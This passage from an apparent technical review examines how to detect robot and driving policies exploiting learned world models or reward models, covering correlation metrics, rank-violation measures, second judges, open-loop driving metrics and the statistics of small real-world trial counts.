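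Another experiment started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing this layer, which holds only about 1% of the model's parameters, cut the reward to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. A likelihood score therefore can't rule out models that lead to low reward. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, because the changes were a deliberate attack.

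Measuring likelihood over whole stretches of a trajectory, instead of on random single steps, raised the correlation for cartpole only slightly, according to the project's supplementary page, *mbrl mismatch*.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, review 46 papers that try to bring the two objectives together. They also cite a bound that helps to explain the weak correlations:

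|return in the model − return in the world| ≤ √2 × γR/(1 − γ)² × (√ε + 2√D)

Here R is the largest possible reward, ε is the model's error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and D is the largest KL divergence between that policy's action choices and the new policy's. A more accurate model reduces ε but does not change D. If ε is zero and D is 0.0001, then at γ = 0.99 and R = 1 the bound still allows an error of 280, although two returns can't differ by more than 200. Low error on the recorded data therefore guarantees almost nothing about a policy that differs even slightly from the one that collected it.

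### Predicted and realised return

The most direct test is to run each checkpoint of the policy from the same starting states in the model and in the real environment, and to score both runs with the same formula. A gap between the two scores is not enough to show exploitation, because some models give inaccurate scores for every policy. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) found that its video model predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were.

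A gap between predicted and actual performance is stronger evidence of exploitation if it widens during training. If a model overrates the policy by 10 percentage points both before and after training, the developer can subtract the error. If the gap has grown to 30 points, the policy has moved towards behaviour that the model overrates. Ordinary error in unfamiliar states could also widen the gap, so the developer should also test the model on unoptimised actions in similar states.

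*RoboScape* (2025) saved a robot policy every 250 training epochs and ran each version 100 times in its world model and in a physics simulator. The success rates in the two had a correlation of 0.953. But the policy was learning from 200 demonstrations, not from the world model, so its training did not push it towards the world model's mistakes.

This test also misses faults in the reward. A robot that opens the wrong drawer can score equally high in the model and on real video, so there is no gap to detect.

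### Whether a simulator ranks policies correctly

A developer can use inaccurate predicted success rates to choose between policies, as long as they rank the policies correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore makes agreement between predicted and real outcomes across policies the main target for a world model used as an evaluator. Researchers usually report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings.

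The Spearman correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't show how much misranked policies differ in real success. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) does. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. The Spearman correlation is only 0.5, but the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07, because the real success rates of the swapped policies differ by only 10 percentage points.

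Recent studies often report high agreement between world-model evaluations and the evaluations they are meant to predict. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a world model ranked eight policies in the same order as LIBERO did. The comparison model, a fine-tuned public video generator, underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline overrated policies by showing robots completing tasks after failed grasps, mostly where real success was low. *BWM* (2026) compares six world models on the same five policies, with a vision-language model judging the videos.

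The results are much less consistent on real robots. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) used world-model scores as a first guess at how policies would rank in physical trials. The scores were nearly useless for six general-purpose policies but informative for a towel-folding task, where the researchers had fine-tuned the world model on robot play.

| World model | Policies compared | Reference | Correlation |
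|---|---|---|---|
| *BWM* | Five | Physics simulator | 0.978 (Pearson) |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, tested in *BWM* | Five | Physics simulator | 0.483 (Pearson) |
| *DreamTrue* | Four, each in six conditions | Physics simulator | 0.937 (Spearman) |
| *PrimeSim* | Eight | Physics simulator | 1.00 (Spearman) |
| Fine-tuned video generator in *PrimeSim* | Eight | Physics simulator | 0.90 (Spearman) |
| General tasks in *AnyRank* | Six | Real robots | 0.05 |
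| Towel folding in *AnyRank* | Policies for one task | Real robots | 0.89 |

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of policies. Those in *PrimeSim* had success rates from 29% to 85%, while the six general-purpose policies had average progress scores between 0.35 and 0.46, making them much harder to tell apart. Adding one very weak policy to a group can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the simulator can't distinguish between the others.

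Tests on real robots sometimes confirm these models' predictions. Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real trials and report that their simulator ranked eight policies accurately. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt their best policy most, with a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates differed from real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average.

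However, the policies that Choromanski and colleagues ranked had learned from human demonstrations. A simulator can rank such policies perfectly and still overrate one that was trained inside it, which is why Wang and colleagues separate ranking from optimisation. A better test would also rank successive checkpoints of a policy trained in the simulator. If the simulator scores the last checkpoint above an earlier one that does better on the real robot, the developer has found the kind of reversed pair that defines model exploitation.

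### Other judges and separate counts

A second evaluator that was not used in training can catch a fault in the reward, but only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the drawer experiments, a developer who trained with Robometer and checked the results with RoboReward-8B would have learned little, because both make the same mistake. A sensor on each drawer would have revealed the problem immediately. The second score also stops being independent once developers use it to choose between checkpoints, because that choice is itself a form of optimisation.

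Counting particular failures avoids the need for one overall judge. Luo and colleagues noticed the wrong-drawer problem because they counted those attempts separately while overall success was rising. Choromanski and colleagues watched generated videos of their best policy with unfamiliar objects and found that many failures came from handling the wrong object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the robot reached for a banana. They also searched the simulator for unsafe behaviour and found the simulated robot closing a laptop without first moving scissors out of the way. The real robot did the same when they set up the scene with props.

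Such counts cover only the failures someone thought to name, and small tests miss rare failures. If a failure never occurs in 40 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

### Four ways to test a driving policy

The easiest driving test to run is *open-loop*. It compares the policy's planned path or controls with those of a human driver in recorded scenes, and the plan never affects what happens next. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, point out that two plans can be equally far from the human's path even if one enters an empty lane and the other hits a car. Most recorded driving is also uneventful, so the average error is a poor measure of how the policy handles emergencies.

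They measured how well such scores predict driving in CARLA, a simulator where the policy controls the car. They tested 82 models that differed in network design, inputs and length of training, some deliberately degraded by dropout. They judged driving by CARLA's driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. One established metric, which checks only whether steering falls in the same broad category as the driver's, had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score. Another, which counts steering errors larger than a tenth of the driver's own steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

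Their own metric gives more weight to errors where the model is unsure. For each recorded scene, it multiplies the error by

uᵞ

where u is the variance of the policy's outputs across dropout masks and the exponent γ, which is not the discount factor here, sets how much uncertainty counts. It then averages over scenes and combines several kinds of error. The correlation with the driving score was 0.69, or 0.80 when an ensemble supplied the variance. Aich and colleagues report that the metric also tracked every other closed-loop measure they studied, including collisions and infractions, more closely than the established metrics did. They tuned the weights that combine the errors, so part of the advantage may come from fitting.

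This metric would be dangerous to use as a reward. A policy that is confidently wrong has a variance near zero, so its errors barely count towards the metric. None of the 82 models was trained to minimise the metric, and the correlation could be much weaker for a model that was.

Replay scores such as NAVSIM's check for collisions with cars that can't react. In CARLA, the NAVSIM score predicted driving performance less well than the uncertainty-weighted metric did. Aich and colleagues suggest that this is because of its assumptions about how other road users react. The score also covers only a few seconds, so it can miss small steering errors that would slowly take a car out of its lane. Replay can also be too harsh. On the highway, the 2019 policy failed much less often when other cars could react.

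Reactive simulation lets errors build up and lets other drivers respond, but those drivers are also models, so a policy could learn to force its way into gaps because they always brake. Running the policy among several kinds of simulated driver would help expose this. CARLA also leaves out potholes and brick roads, which Aich and colleagues encountered when they drove small robot cars outdoors. In those outdoor tests, plain control error predicted the driving score better than their uncertainty-weighted version did. They haven't tested the metric on full-sized cars.

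Road tests have real physics and real drivers, but they reveal rare failures slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per 10,000 kilometres, a developer needs about 30,000 kilometres without a crash. An exploit that appears only in unusual traffic could go undetected in a much longer test.

### What 40 trials can miss

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 20 of 40 real trials. After more training in a learned simulator, its predicted return is 20% higher, but it again succeeds in 20 of 40 real trials. The developer has to decide whether the policy has exploited the simulator.

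The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.11

so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 22 percentage points to a rise of 22. If return is proportional to success, the simulator predicted a rise from 50% to 60%, which is well inside that range. Even if the rise were real, the new policy would do no better than the old one in about one such comparison in five. An exact tie is only about 1.5 times as likely if nothing changed as it is if success rose by ten points.

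With 40 trials per policy, a rise must be at least about 30 points for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a ten-point rise with the same reliability takes about 390 trials per policy. If the developer split the 40 trials between the two policies, the interval would widen to ±31 points.

The flat result is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. It isn't evidence of improvement either, and it can't rule out a serious decline, so the developer should keep the old policy in use and reexamine the recorded trials. Predicted return may have risen because the robot finishes faster, so the developer should score the real trials with the same formula used for the predictions. The videos may also show that a new kind of failure has replaced an old one. In further trials, starting both policies from the same object positions would make the comparison more precise. If their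 results differed in only ten of 40 matched pairs, five each way, the interval would shrink to about 15 points either way.

With an ordinary significance test, running more trials until the difference looks convincing would produce too many false alarms. Badithela and colleagues use a sequential test that stays valid no matter when the developer stops, and they let the simulator influence only how the test divides its effort between comparisons. A poor simulator therefore wastes some trials but doesn't invalidate the result. Even a good simulator saves few trials, cutting the number needed in the towel-folding task from 204 to 195. Policies that perform similarly still take many trials to separate. After 5,106 real evaluations of seven general-purpose policies, the test couldn't distinguish the best five from one another.
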